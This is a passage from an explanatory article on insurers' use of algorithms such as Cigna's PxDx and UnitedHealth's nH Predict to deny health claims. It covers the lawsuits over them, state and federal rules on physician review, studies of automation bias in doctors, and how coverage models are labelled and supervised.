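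The other three plaintiffs could proceed with their claim that Cigna breached its duties to plan members under ERISA. The judge allowed it because Cigna itself requires a human doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). Two of the three could also argue that Cigna broke California's older rule that only a physician or competent professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. A judge deciding a motion like this mostly assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling is not a finding that Cigna's doctors failed to review anything.

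By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed an October 29 deadline for the plaintiffs to ask to represent everyone with the same complaint. The court had earlier set a trial for November 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

### Six things a reviewer needs

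PxDx, as the former employees describe it, lacked so much of what a reviewer needs that it is hard to tell which gap mattered most. The earlier example of the hip patient, who lives alone and cannot yet manage stairs, is more useful for isolating a single gap. Suppose a physician reviews her request for ten more days with everything a reviewer needs except one thing.

A physician's review can fail because the reviewer lacks access to the full record. Suppose a rehabilitation specialist has half an hour for a case and no pressure from anyone, but the summary she reads leaves out the stairs in the patient's home. She denies the request in good faith, and her reasoning would be sound if the summary were complete. A reviewer does not have to read the whole record, since a hospital chart can run to hundreds of pages, but she needs to be able to open the original notes and call the facility when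 something is missing.

Another physician has the whole chart, including a therapist's note on page 40 about the stairs. But he has 120 cases to finish in an eight-hour shift, or four minutes each, so he stops reading at page 12 and doesn't reach the note.

A third physician has the chart and enough time to read it, but he is a dermatologist. He reads that the patient can walk the length of a corridor with a walking frame, takes this for a good recovery and denies the request. A doctor who looks after people with hip fractures would have asked whether she could get in and out of her home.

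It is harder to tell from outside whether a reviewer is free to disagree with the software. She might know that a patient needs a ten-day stay but approve only four days, because her employer's appraisals penalize her for every stay longer than the software predicted. The file would not show that reason.

A productivity target can push physicians towards denials even if nobody at the company tells them to deny claims or wants them to. Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. Cigna says that they have no incentive to deny claims and that the savings go to its clients. But suppose an approval takes 15 minutes to write up and a denial takes two. In an eight-hour day, a doctor could complete 32 approvals or 240 denials. A target based on the number of cases cleared would then favour denials, and a fee for each case would favour them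 more strongly. A fixed salary helps only if the scorecard doesn't affect the doctor's pay or job. Mello and colleagues report a worry that insurers press reviewers to follow AI recommendations closely to cut costs, and note that insurers had this motive before they had the software.

A reviewer may also be free to say what she thinks but lack the power to approve care. For example, her software might let her only deny a request or refer it to a business manager, who makes the decision and can treat her opinion as advice. Coverage criteria can also take away her power to approve. If a policy pays for a vitamin D test only when the patient already has a documented deficiency, and the reviewer may not depart from the policy, she has to uphold the denial even if she completely agrees with the patient's doctor.

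The last requirement is a written reason specific to the patient. Suppose a physician reads everything and denies a patient extra days of skilled care because, according to the chart, her sister lives on the ground floor and has a spare room. That is a real decision, and perhaps a good one, but the insurer's letter tells the patient only that she "does not meet criteria for continued skilled care". The sister moved away in March, and the patient never learns that she should say so. Without specific reasons, the person appealing cannot tell a careful decision from a careless one. Having to write a specific reason also makes the physician find a fact to support the denial.

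Cigna says its PxDx letters give specific reasons, and its medical officer told the court that they list the services, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy. A doctor's office needs that information to fix a billing error, but it explains very little to a patient whose diagnosis was right and whose coverage policy was circular.

### UnitedHealth and the predicted discharge date

The lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict is mainly about whether employees were free to disagree with the tool, and most of the commonly repeated claims about it are still allegations. Families of Medicare Advantage patients filed the suit in Minnesota in November 2023 against UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth. The tool compares a patient with earlier patients to estimate how long she will need care after leaving hospital. The complaint alleges that the company used these estimates to cut off payment,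 told employees to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed those who departed from the predictions.

For one patient with a predicted stay of 15 days, 1% is less than four hours, so a target like that would make sense only as an average over many patients. Suppose an employee handles 100 such patients, with 1,500 predicted days in total. The target leaves her 15 days of slack, and a ten-day extension for the hip patient uses two thirds of it. If the allegation is accurate, she could not approve a second such extension without missing the target or shortening someone else's stay, even if she agreed with the patient's doctor that it was needed.

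UnitedHealth has said that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. The company describes the tool as a guide that helps staff tell families and facilities what care a patient may need, and says that decisions are based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. That could be formally true even if the prediction determines the day someone first asks whether to stop paying.

The complaint also says the tool has an error rate of more than 90%. This figure is based on the share of appealed denials that were later reversed. But according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal, so the error rate for the rest is unknown.

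The inspector general's figures for skilled nursing are better evidence but have a similar gap. Out of 1,000 denials, insurers reversed 171 on appeal and upheld nine, and nobody tested the other 820. The share of denials that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from less than a fifth to nearly all. Neither set of numbers measures the accuracy of nH Predict. Its predictions could be right on average while staff apply them too rigidly, and a physician can wrongly deny care for reasons unrelated to the prediction.

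The court has not decided whether the tool caused any denials. Judge John Tunheim held that federal Medicare law pre-empts several of the state-law claims but let breach-of-contract claims proceed, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs rely on plan documents under which clinicians would make the coverage decisions.

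On March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to turn over a set of documents that ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* calls expansive. They include internal records on whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. In the latest step, on September 1, the magistrate judge let UnitedHealth amend its answer to the complaint and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026).

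Both lawsuits have got this far largely because the insurers promised that a clinician would decide. An insurer that promised less in its plan documents might be harder to sue, which is a reason not to rely on contracts to require a clinician's decision.

### How the rules handle these conditions

Medicare Advantage has the most developed federal rule. Since January 2024, its insurers have had to base each medical necessity decision on the individual patient's circumstances, and may not rely on software that ignores them. In February 2024, CMS applied this rule to predictions like nH Predict's. According to Holland & Knight's *Regulation of AI in Healthcare Utilization Management and Prior Authorization Increases*, the guidance allows an insurer to use software to help predict how long a stay will last, but not to end the stay based on the prediction alone.

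For the hip patient, this means that someone has to find out how she is doing on day 15 before the insurer can stop paying. The rule covers what the reviewer should consider in some detail but barely addresses the reviewer's working conditions. It sets no minimum time for a review and no limit on quotas.

State legislators have been trying to add the missing requirements. Two nearly identical Pennsylvania bills, HB 1925 and SB 1113, would require a healthcare provider to review the patient's clinical records, document the assessment and exercise judgment independent of the AI's recommendation before denying care, according to Mondaq (2026). Oklahoma's HB 3675 would require a "qualified human professional" to review each determination, but it would not require independent judgment or stop the reviewer from relying on the software's output. A nurse who opened each file and simply agreed with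 the software's recommendation to deny would satisfy the Oklahoma bill but violate the Pennsylvania bills, though the violation could be hard to prove.

| Measure | What the reviewer must examine | Independence from the software | Record of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rule and 2024 guidance | The patient's condition, history, notes and doctor's recommendations | Insurer may not rely on software alone | Denial notice must give specific reasons |
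| Pennsylvania HB 1925 and SB 1113 | Clinical records and other pertinent information | Required for denials | Reviewer documents the assessment |
| Louisiana SB 246 | All medical records | AI may only assist | Physician signs the denial |
| Oklahoma HB 3675 | Not specified | Not required | No explicit requirement, but the state may audit at any time |

The state measures in the table were all still bills in spring 2026. As Mondaq describes it, Pennsylvania's bill would require a provider to review the records before issuing "any determination", which would include approvals. That would end the automatic approvals that patients and doctors like, an effect the bill's sponsors may not have intended.

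Georgia's SB 444, which passed the state Senate unanimously, says insurers may not base coverage decisions "solely" on AI. Its sponsor, Senator Kay Kirkpatrick, a retired orthopaedic surgeon, wants a human to review the information before an insurer denies a patient coverage. In a House committee in March 2026, Representative Todd Jones objected that a reviewer could look at a case "for a microsecond and sign it" and let every denial through, WSB-TV reported.

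Jones has a point about "solely", because if a doctor signs after a glance, the insurer can argue that the decision didn't rest solely on the software. The Medicare Advantage guidance has a similar weakness, but it also specifies what the decision must rest on, and an auditor can check a denial against that. Similarly, Maryland's insurance regulators told ProPublica that medical directors would find it hard to comply with a state law requiring objective and flexible review if they were "truly rubber-stamping" PxDx's output.

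### Same specialty, same state

The AMA's model state bill would allow denials only by physicians who work in the specialty that usually manages the condition and are licensed in the patient's state.

The example of the dermatologist above supports the specialty rule. One argument against the rule is that specialty is only a rough proxy for relevant knowledge. An orthopaedic surgeon has the same specialty as the surgeon who repaired the patient's hip, but a geriatrician probably knows more about whether she can live alone. Recent experience treating the condition is a better test, but an insurer could more easily interpret it loosely, so a regulator would have to be able to check the reviewer's experience.

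Cost and delay depend on how narrowly the rules define who may review each denial. Imagine an insurer that denies 600 requests a month, spread evenly over 30 specialties and 20 states. If reviewers must only match the specialty, the insurer needs 30 groups of reviewers, each with 20 denials a month. If they must also be licensed in the patient's state, there are 600 combinations with one denial each. Doctors can hold licences in several states, which helps, but in a small specialty one reviewer's holiday could stop the work. Medicare Advantage insurers have little time to find a substitute, because they must answer urgent requests within 72 hours and standard ones within seven days. Reviews also take scarce specialists away from patients, who may already be waiting months for an appointment.

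Requiring reviewers to hold a state licence does less good for the burden it imposes than requiring relevant clinical experience. A licence usefully lets the state's medical board discipline a reviewer who signs without reading, but it doesn't ensure that she knows the condition under review. A sensible compromise would require experience with the condition whenever the criteria leave room for judgment, guarantee a specialist on appeal, and require neither when the only problem is a missing billing code. The state could get most of the benefit of licensing by making the insurer's medical director answerable to the state medical board, as California does for health plans.

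### Could anyone prove that a review took place?

An obvious response to Jones's microsecond is to set a minimum review time. For prior authorization, this would take fewer doctors than one might expect. At ten minutes each, reviewing a year's 4.1 million Medicare Advantage denials would take about 683,000 hours, or the work of roughly 380 full-time doctors across the whole programme, and some of that reading already happens. Under the same rule, most PxDx denials would cost Cigna more than they save, and it would probably go back to paying many of those claims. Some people would count that as a success, although it would mean paying for some tests that patients didn't need.

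A minimum review time changes the insurer's incentive. If the company has to pay for ten minutes of a doctor's time whether or not she reads the chart, it saves nothing by having her skip it. The time recorded is still weak evidence about any single case, because a doctor can leave a chart open while she answers email, and some requests take only two minutes to review.

A log of which documents the reviewer opened is better evidence, but it can only rule out a real review, not confirm one. If an auditor pulls 1,000 denials and finds that nobody opened the medical record in 400 of them, then any of those 400 decisions that depended on the record did not get a real review, even if a physician signed it. The auditor knows only that someone opened the record in the other 600. If insurers knew that regulators checked these logs, doctors would soon start opening records without reading them.

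Mello and colleagues propose that insurers attest that a medical professional assesses complex requests without an AI tool first summarising the file and recommending a denial. An attestation doesn't guarantee compliance, but a log can reveal a breach by showing whether the summary was on the screen before the chart.

The written reason is the hardest of these to fake by hand. If a denial cites a detail from the social worker's note, such as the sister on the ground floor, that suggests somebody read the note, and an auditor can check the detail against it. This is weaker evidence now that language models can find the detail and draft the reason for a doctor, who could sign it in 1.2 seconds.

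## Whether physicians catch a machine's mistakes

Laws that require a physician to examine each denial assume that a qualified doctor who sees a wrong recommendation will usually reject it. In *Denial*, an article on insurers' algorithms, Mello (2024) called human reviewers "the expected bulwark against error".

How much physician reviews protect patients depends on how often the physicians catch errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software proposes 1,000 denials and 150 of them are wrong. Physicians who catch 80% of the errors leave 30 patients wrongly denied, while those who catch 30% leave 105. Both groups have examined every case, and a regulator looking at the signatures could not tell them apart. The catch rate means little without the number of correct denials the physicians reverse, since a physician who approved every case would catch all 150 errors.

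The main reason to expect physicians to catch few of a machine's mistakes is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence or one's own judgment contradicts it. Researchers first described this bias in aviation and have since tested for it in doctors many times.

### Doctors who received wrong answers

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.

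A randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested how errors in a language model's advice affect physicians' diagnoses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports that 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. Those physicians got the leading diagnosis right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the physicians who received error-free recommendations.

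That gap understates the problem in one way, because half of the cases in the flawed group had sound recommendations. If the three flawed cases account for the whole difference, the physicians got the diagnosis right in only about 62% of them. But the comparison group had correct AI advice rather than none, so some of the gap may come from the help that group received. The trial can't show how many physicians in the flawed group would have found the right answer without AI.

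For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, then showed them a language model's answers with sources and let them revise their own answers. The model's errors were its own, not planted for the study. In 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of these (64.6%).

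So to catch a wrong recommendation, a physician usually has to be able to reach the right answer and then keep to it with a different one on the screen. Suppose the physicians in the invented example would judge 80% of the 150 wrong denials correctly on their own, and hold to that judgment 65% of the time. Neither rate looks terrible by itself, but together they mean the physicians would catch 52% of the wrong denials, leaving 72 patients wrongly denied.

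### Doctors who did better than their advice

The best evidence on the other side comes from intensive care. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The physicians had to choose a combination of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, and a panel of five experts had already rated every option.

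The AI's advice on these cases was poor. A physician who always followed its single recommended treatment would have made an optimal choice 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw that recommendation made an optimal choice 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians without any AI, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Physicians given bad advice often moved one step away from it, for example to a little more fluid, and ended up with a better plan. One participant spent longer on the case because "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". But physicians also chose exactly the recommended plan 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% when they had no AI, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the plan was a poor one.

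Some coverage decisions allow this sort of adjustment, as when a physician approves four of the hip patient's ten extra days. A request for a scan has no intermediate option. Adjustment could also do harm in the hip patient's case, since a physician who only partly corrects a bad recommendation still denies six days that the patient needed.

Sivaraman and colleagues also ran the model on the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, its recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the original clinicians' decisions, but in the more complex cases that advantage disappeared by most of the measures they tried. This matters for insurers that let software approve the easy requests and send the rest to physicians. A model that is 95% accurate across all requests could be much less accurate on the ones a physician reviews, and she would be wrong to assume the overall rate applies to them.

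### Experience, training and explanations

Experience only partly protected the radiologists in the mammography study from wrong suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers rated 45.5% of the images correctly, more than twice the beginners' rate but far below their own usual 82.3%.

The evidence on training is weaker. All the physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. The course may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

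Warnings about particular recommendations look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a numerical rating averaged from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). An insurer could copy this cheaply, but it would work only for errors that the other models can detect. If the file doesn't mention the hip patient's stairs, all three might rate the denial as sound.

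Explanations are the most commonly suggested remedy, and the results are mixed. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Those who saw a step-by-step explanation were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

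The paper concludes that step-by-step explanations help physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but its figures give this only limited support. Radiologists adopted a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and between 25% and 31% of the time when it came with almost none. Part of the gain may have come from the model, which was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned in steps and 75% when it did not. With the third format, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, radiologists adopted a wrong leading diagnosis between 63% and 80% of the time, although such a list ought to make a doctor consider more possibilities.

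Cited sources can also make physicians more likely to accept a wrong answer. In the dermatology study, physicians rated whether the cited sources supported the model's answer. When that answer was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no support for the model's, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought a source supported it. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign support at random, so physicians who already doubted themselves may have been more likely to see it. The finding is still a concern for insurers, because a recommended denial would normally cite a coverage criterion and perhaps a line from the patient's notes, and both citations can be accurate even when the conclusion is wrong.

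### No one has tested the insurers' reviewers

All of these physicians were diagnosing or treating patients. No one appears to have published an experiment on the people who review requests for insurers. Mello and her co-authors wrote in *Health Affairs* in January 2026 that "no studies have compared rates of denials or wrongful denials" in reviews with and without AI. *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization*, an article in the trade publication Becker's, quotes this passage and their complaint that insurers have not shared how long reviewers spend on the files they deny.

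The closest substitute is a study of chart auditors. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment* (McLeod, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) examined ten licensed therapists who check intake notes from a large American network of mental health providers against a 13-item list. In August 2025, the network began showing them a language model's pass or fail recommendation for each item, with its reasons. The researchers compared 9,711 notes from before the change with 2,677 from after.

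The average pass rate rose by about 2%, but the changes for individual auditors ranged from a 35% fall to a 35% rise. The large changes were on items where auditors agreed with the AI more than 90% of the time. Nobody independently checked which ratings were right, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. Still, an insurer's overall denial rate could stay nearly the same after it introduces AI even if the AI changed individual reviewers' decisions.

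The diagnostic experiments resemble insurance review in one important respect, though they differ in many others. The physicians read about a patient they would never meet and had to decide whether to accept a suggested answer.

Nobody in the trials gained from a wrong diagnosis, whereas an insurer saves money when its reviewer accepts a wrong denial, at least until someone appeals. The trial in Pakistan allowed more than 12 minutes a case, and even the sepsis physicians' median of 106 seconds was about ninety times the average reported for Cigna's PxDx denials. A treating doctor may see the patient come back sicker after an error, but an insurer's reviewer seldom learns what happened to someone she denied. A run of generous approvals, however, will show up in her employer's accounts.

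Errors are probably rarer in practice, too. The researchers in Pakistan put errors in half of the recommendations they gave the flawed group, while in the invented example about one in seven is wrong. A reviewer who has just read twenty sound recommendations has some reason to check the next one less carefully.

The insurer's reviewer has a few advantages over the physicians in these trials. She applies written criteria to a narrower question than "what is wrong with this patient?", and she may have judged hundreds of similar requests. I think the incentives and the shortage of time matter more, so that insurers' reviewers catch fewer errors than the trial physicians did, but this is only a guess. An insurer could test it by having independent physicians prepare files with recommendations they know to be wrong, mixing these into the normal queue, and counting how many its reviewers catch.

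### When the summary leaves something out

In the experiments with planted errors, physicians saw a wrong answer alongside the complete case. An AI-written summary can mislead a physician even when it gives no wrong answer.

The rehabilitation specialist whose summary left out the hip patient's stairs reached the denial herself, rather than deferring to a machine. Training her to distrust recommendations or keeping a recommended denial off her screen would therefore not have helped.

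This limits what even a careful reviewer can catch. If 50 of the 150 wrong denials depend on a fact that the summary omits, a physician who catches 80% of the errors she can see will catch 80 of the other 100. That leaves 70 wrong denials, instead of the 30 that would remain if she could see every error. An auditor who read the same summaries would find nothing careless in her reasoning.

Some evidence about AI-written material in ordinary care is reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some physicians had help from a chatbot called PreA. The researchers checked these physicians' notes for signs that they had adopted PreA's assessments, and could barely distinguish the notes from those of physicians without the chatbot. But the physicians in the trial were seeing patients and could ask about anything the chatbot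 had missed. An insurer's physician does not see the patient, so she has to realise that something is missing before she thinks of calling the facility.

### Review without the AI, or before it

Mello and colleagues propose an attestation that would limit AI to approving straightforward requests and have medical professionals judge complex ones without an AI summary or a recommended denial. This is a strict answer to both problems, because the reviewer would have no AI answer to defer to and would see evidence that software hadn't selected. Mello and colleagues consider a thorough human review before a denial necessary "even if less time is saved".

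The proposal does not define a complex request, but this may matter less than it seems, because if AI may be used only for approvals, every request that might end in a denial has to go to a person anyway. A larger gap is that the proposal keeps nurses' summaries and recommendations. A nurse's summary can also leave out the stairs, and a nurse's recommendation to deny can also influence a physician.

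Nobody has measured how much physician time the proposal would add, and the amount could vary a lot. The chart auditors saved an average of 0.71 minutes a note with AI. If physicians lost the same amount on each of the 4.1 million Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, the proposal would add about 48,500 hours a year, or the work of 27 full-time doctors. An insurer's summary could save more time than that, because it may replace a chart of several hundred pages, whereas the auditors were still expected to review the note itself. If the summary saves ten minutes a case, working without it would take about 380 more doctors, as many as a ten-minute minimum review would. Much of that larger saving would come from physicians not reading the record, which is what Mello and colleagues object to.

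A milder rule would let the physician see the AI's answer only after she has recorded her own. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders with 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on a set of diagnostic cases. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. The difference between 85% and 82% was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to detect a difference of that size. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher.

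The AI scored 87% on its own, so physicians mostly gained by being influenced by it, which makes this result weaker evidence against judging first than it looks. The trial offers little evidence about what happens when the machine is wrong. The dermatology study offers more, and it is not very encouraging, because those physicians had all committed to an answer beforehand and still gave up a right one in about a third of the cases where the model was wrong.

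In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who judged a case before seeing the model's answer took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half excluding participants who did not follow the instructions. Over 4.1 million denials, the extra time would take roughly 35 to 60 doctors. Having physicians judge first also gives the insurer a record of every time a physician changed her mind, and in which direction. But the software should produce its answer without access to hers. When the physicians went first, the model's supposedly independent list of diagnoses included all of theirs in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the model went first.

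| What the physician works from | Protection against a wrong recommendation | Protection against an omission in the AI's summary |
|---|---|---|
| AI summary and recommended denial together | None beyond her own scepticism | None |
| AI summary, then her own judgment, then the recommendation | Partial | None |
| Original file, then her own judgment, then the AI's output | Partial | Yes |
| Original file only | Yes | Yes |

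The third arrangement would be safer if the AI's output could change a physician's decision to deny a request but not her decision to approve one. If she decided to deny, she would look at the output before the denial went out, in case it changed her mind. The insurer would pay for some care that the AI had correctly questioned.

### Reviewers also make mistakes

The strict proposal has another drawback besides the time it takes, because physicians who work alone are often wrong. The unaided sepsis physicians made an optimal choice less than half the time, and as a group they chose between seven and eight different treatments for an average case. Those cases were deliberately hard, but many of the requests that reach an insurer's physician are hard too. Stanford Health Policy notes that human reviewers and older algorithms both make frequent errors in processing claims.

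AI corrected more errors than it introduced in the studies that counted both. After seeing the model's answer, the dermatology physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Keeping AI away from difficult requests would have prevented the 23 new errors and 12 lower scores, but also the 110 corrections and 52 higher scores.

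AI may also find evidence that a tired reader misses. After the chart auditors began to see AI recommendations, they found in more notes that the therapist had recorded the patient's history of trauma. McLeod and colleagues suggest that auditors easily overlook this information because it can be scattered through a note, although they can't rule out that the auditors were just deferring to the AI. The same kind of search could find a therapist's remark about stairs on page 40 of a chart. Under the one-way rule, an insurer could use it to look for reasons to approve a request that a physician was about to deny.

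Review with AI therefore has to be compared with review without it, which may not be very accurate. In the older federal review, experts judged 13% of Medicare Advantage prior authorization denials to be errors, after whatever human review the insurers had given them. In the invented example, physicians who catch 30% of the errors issue 955 denials, and 11% of those are wrong. If they catch 80%, about 3% of their denials are wrong.

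## Supervising how a coverage model is built

Even careful reviewers miss some of a coverage model's mistakes, so it matters how many the model makes. Developers largely determine that number before an insurer uses the model, through choices that look technical but often involve medical judgment. Design supervision would give physicians control over those choices.

### The task and the patients

For the hip patient's request for ten more days of rehabilitation, a developer could build a model to estimate how long patients like her usually stay, whether her file meets the coverage criteria, or whether the insurer would have approved such a request in the past. An insurer could use any of these estimates to sort her request, but only the one about the coverage criteria concerns medical necessity. A physician supervising the design could insist that the model assess those criteria. The physician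 might also allow the length-of-stay estimate for planning but bar staff from using it as a reason to stop paying.

Using a model for some tasks is a bad idea, however well it performs them. Mello and colleagues describe tools that predict whether an appeal is likely to succeed. If such a tool is trained on the insurer's past behavior, the denials of an insurer that rarely reverses itself will look sound, which gives the insurer a reason to keep denying.

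The physician can also ask which patients the training data include. Records of past requests omit patients whose doctors never requested the service, perhaps because no specialist was nearby or because the doctors expected a refusal. Bair (2026), in *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare*, a commentary on Medicare's WISeR pilot, points out that billing records reflect differences in access, language and paperwork as well as in illness. A physician who knows the service can often name the patients the data miss or misrepresent. She could have the developer find more of their records, or keep the model from handling their requests.

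### Where the right answers come from

The reference label deserves most of a supervising physician's time, because a model learns to reproduce whatever answers its developers give it.

An insurer's own past decisions are the easiest source of training labels, because it has many of them and each comes with a file. Suppose that out of 1,000 past requests the insurer denied 100, that 40 of those denials were wrong, and that all 900 approvals were right. A developer whose model reproduces all 1,000 decisions can report 100% accuracy. Measured against corrected labels, which count the 40 as approvals, the same model's accuracy is still 96%, a high score for a model that is wrong in 40% of its denials.

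| Model | Score against old labels | Score against corrected labels | Denials | Wrong denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the insurer's history | 100% | 96% | 100 | 40 |
| Approves everything | 90% | 94% | 0 | 0 |
| Judges every request correctly | 96% | 100% | 60 | 0 |

A developer who had only the old labels would choose the copy over the model that is always right. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because most requests deserve approval and a model that approves everything scores 94%. A physician should instead ask what share of the proposed denials are wrong and how many unwarranted requests the model approves.

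Mello and colleagues warn that training a model on an insurer's past decisions entrenches old denials by treating them as evidence of what care was appropriate. Bair has the same worry about Medicare's WISeR pilot, where "what got paid before" could become the signal for what Medicare should pay now. The participating companies receive a share of the spending they prevent. CMS also adjusts their pay for quality measures such as successful appeals, but they still have little financial reason to look for wrongful denials in their training data.

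An old denial may not reflect a medical judgment. Bair wants every WISeR denial to specify whether documents were missing, the care was not medically necessary, or the patient had not first tried some other treatment. A developer who labels all of these "denied" trains the model to treat missing documents the same way as unnecessary care.

Correcting the labels with appeal results would leave most of the errors in place. At 2024 Medicare Advantage rates, patients would appeal 11 or 12 of the 100 denials, and the insurer would reverse about nine. Even if all nine were among the 40 wrong ones, 31 wrongful denials would stay in the data as correct answers. A model that reproduced the corrected labels would issue 91 denials, about a third of them wrong, and would again score 100% against those labels.

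Gartner (2025), in *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus*, used 73,987 external appeals from New York and California to develop models that predict from a short description whether the outside reviewer would overturn the denial. The most accurate model was right 74% of the time. GPT-4o mini, a general language model, was right 53% of the time, the same as answering "upheld" in every case. Gartner warns against treating such predictions as judgments of which denials deserved to be overturned. The data cover only denials appealed to an outside reviewer, mostly for people over 50 with commercial plans, and past outcomes contain biases that he could not adequately correct.

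Gartner also had to remove text that revealed the outcome, since many case summaries included the reviewer's reasoning. An insurer that uses appeals as labels can make a related mistake. Suppose the hip patient wins on appeal because her doctor finally mentions the stairs. The developer must attach the approval to the updated file. The original file should be labeled "ask for more information", because labeling it as an approval would teach the model to approve requests that lack the evidence.

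A panel of physicians can judge the files without seeing what the insurer decided, and so can correct wrongful denials that nobody appealed. If five panellists each spend ten minutes on a file, the 100 denials take about 83 hours of physician time, and all 1,000 requests take about 833. The panel could save time by reading every denial and only a sample of the approvals. But panellists see only what is in the file, so they too would miss the stairs unless someone called the facility.

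A label based on what happened to the patient afterwards depends on the care she actually received, so it may not show how much she needed, even though it looks like the most objective choice. If the insurer stops paying on day 14 and the hip patient goes home and does not fall, nobody knows whether ten more days would have left her walking better. She may have been lucky, or her family may have paid for the extra days. As with the asthma patients in the pneumonia data, a good outcome does not prove that someone needed little care. Bair adds that insurance claims are a poor record of pain, mobility and quality of life, the outcomes this patient would care about most.

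A sensible arrangement would use the panel's judgments as the training labels, appeals to find files the panel should review, and outcomes to check whether the panel is consistently too strict or too generous. The insurer's past decisions would then serve only as a record of its earlier practice.

### Predicting the wrong thing accurately

Hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose which patients with complex needs get extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

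The software scored patients by the predicted cost of their care, a plausible stand-in for need because sicker people generally cost more to treat. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

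This could happen even with accurate predictions, because a model that predicts costs correctly for everyone will underestimate the needs of any group on whom the system spends too little. A more careful test against cost data would only have confirmed that the model predicted costs well. The manufacturer found the same bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Retraining the software on a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%, HealthExec reported.

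A coverage model could fail in the same way. Suppose a developer trains a length-of-stay model on the number of days that insurers paid for. Patients who lived alone needed 25 days on average, but insurers stopped paying after 15, and most of these patients went home then. The model predicts 15 days for the next such patient. This prediction counts as accurate because it matches the payment data, and it gives her insurer a reason to stop paying after 15 days. A geriatrician who knew why the earlier stays had ended could have objected, before training began, to using paid days as the label.

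### Panels that include patients

Lenert, Lane and Wehbe (2023), in *Could an artificial intelligence approach to prior authorization be more human?*, proposed training authorization models to imitate expert panels, as an alternative to an industry project for turning insurers' criteria into computer-readable rules. They argued that such rules work well enough for simple requests but poorly for complicated illness, and that automation would only speed up a process that has no fair way to balance competing interests.

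Under the proposal, a doctor's office would send a standard set of data with every request, including the note in which the doctor ordered the treatment. A neural network would then estimate what an expert panel would decide. The panel would represent patients, payers and providers, because each group values the results differently. A certifying body would publicly review each model against cases that national clinical leaders had judged. Human oversight and appeals would remain.

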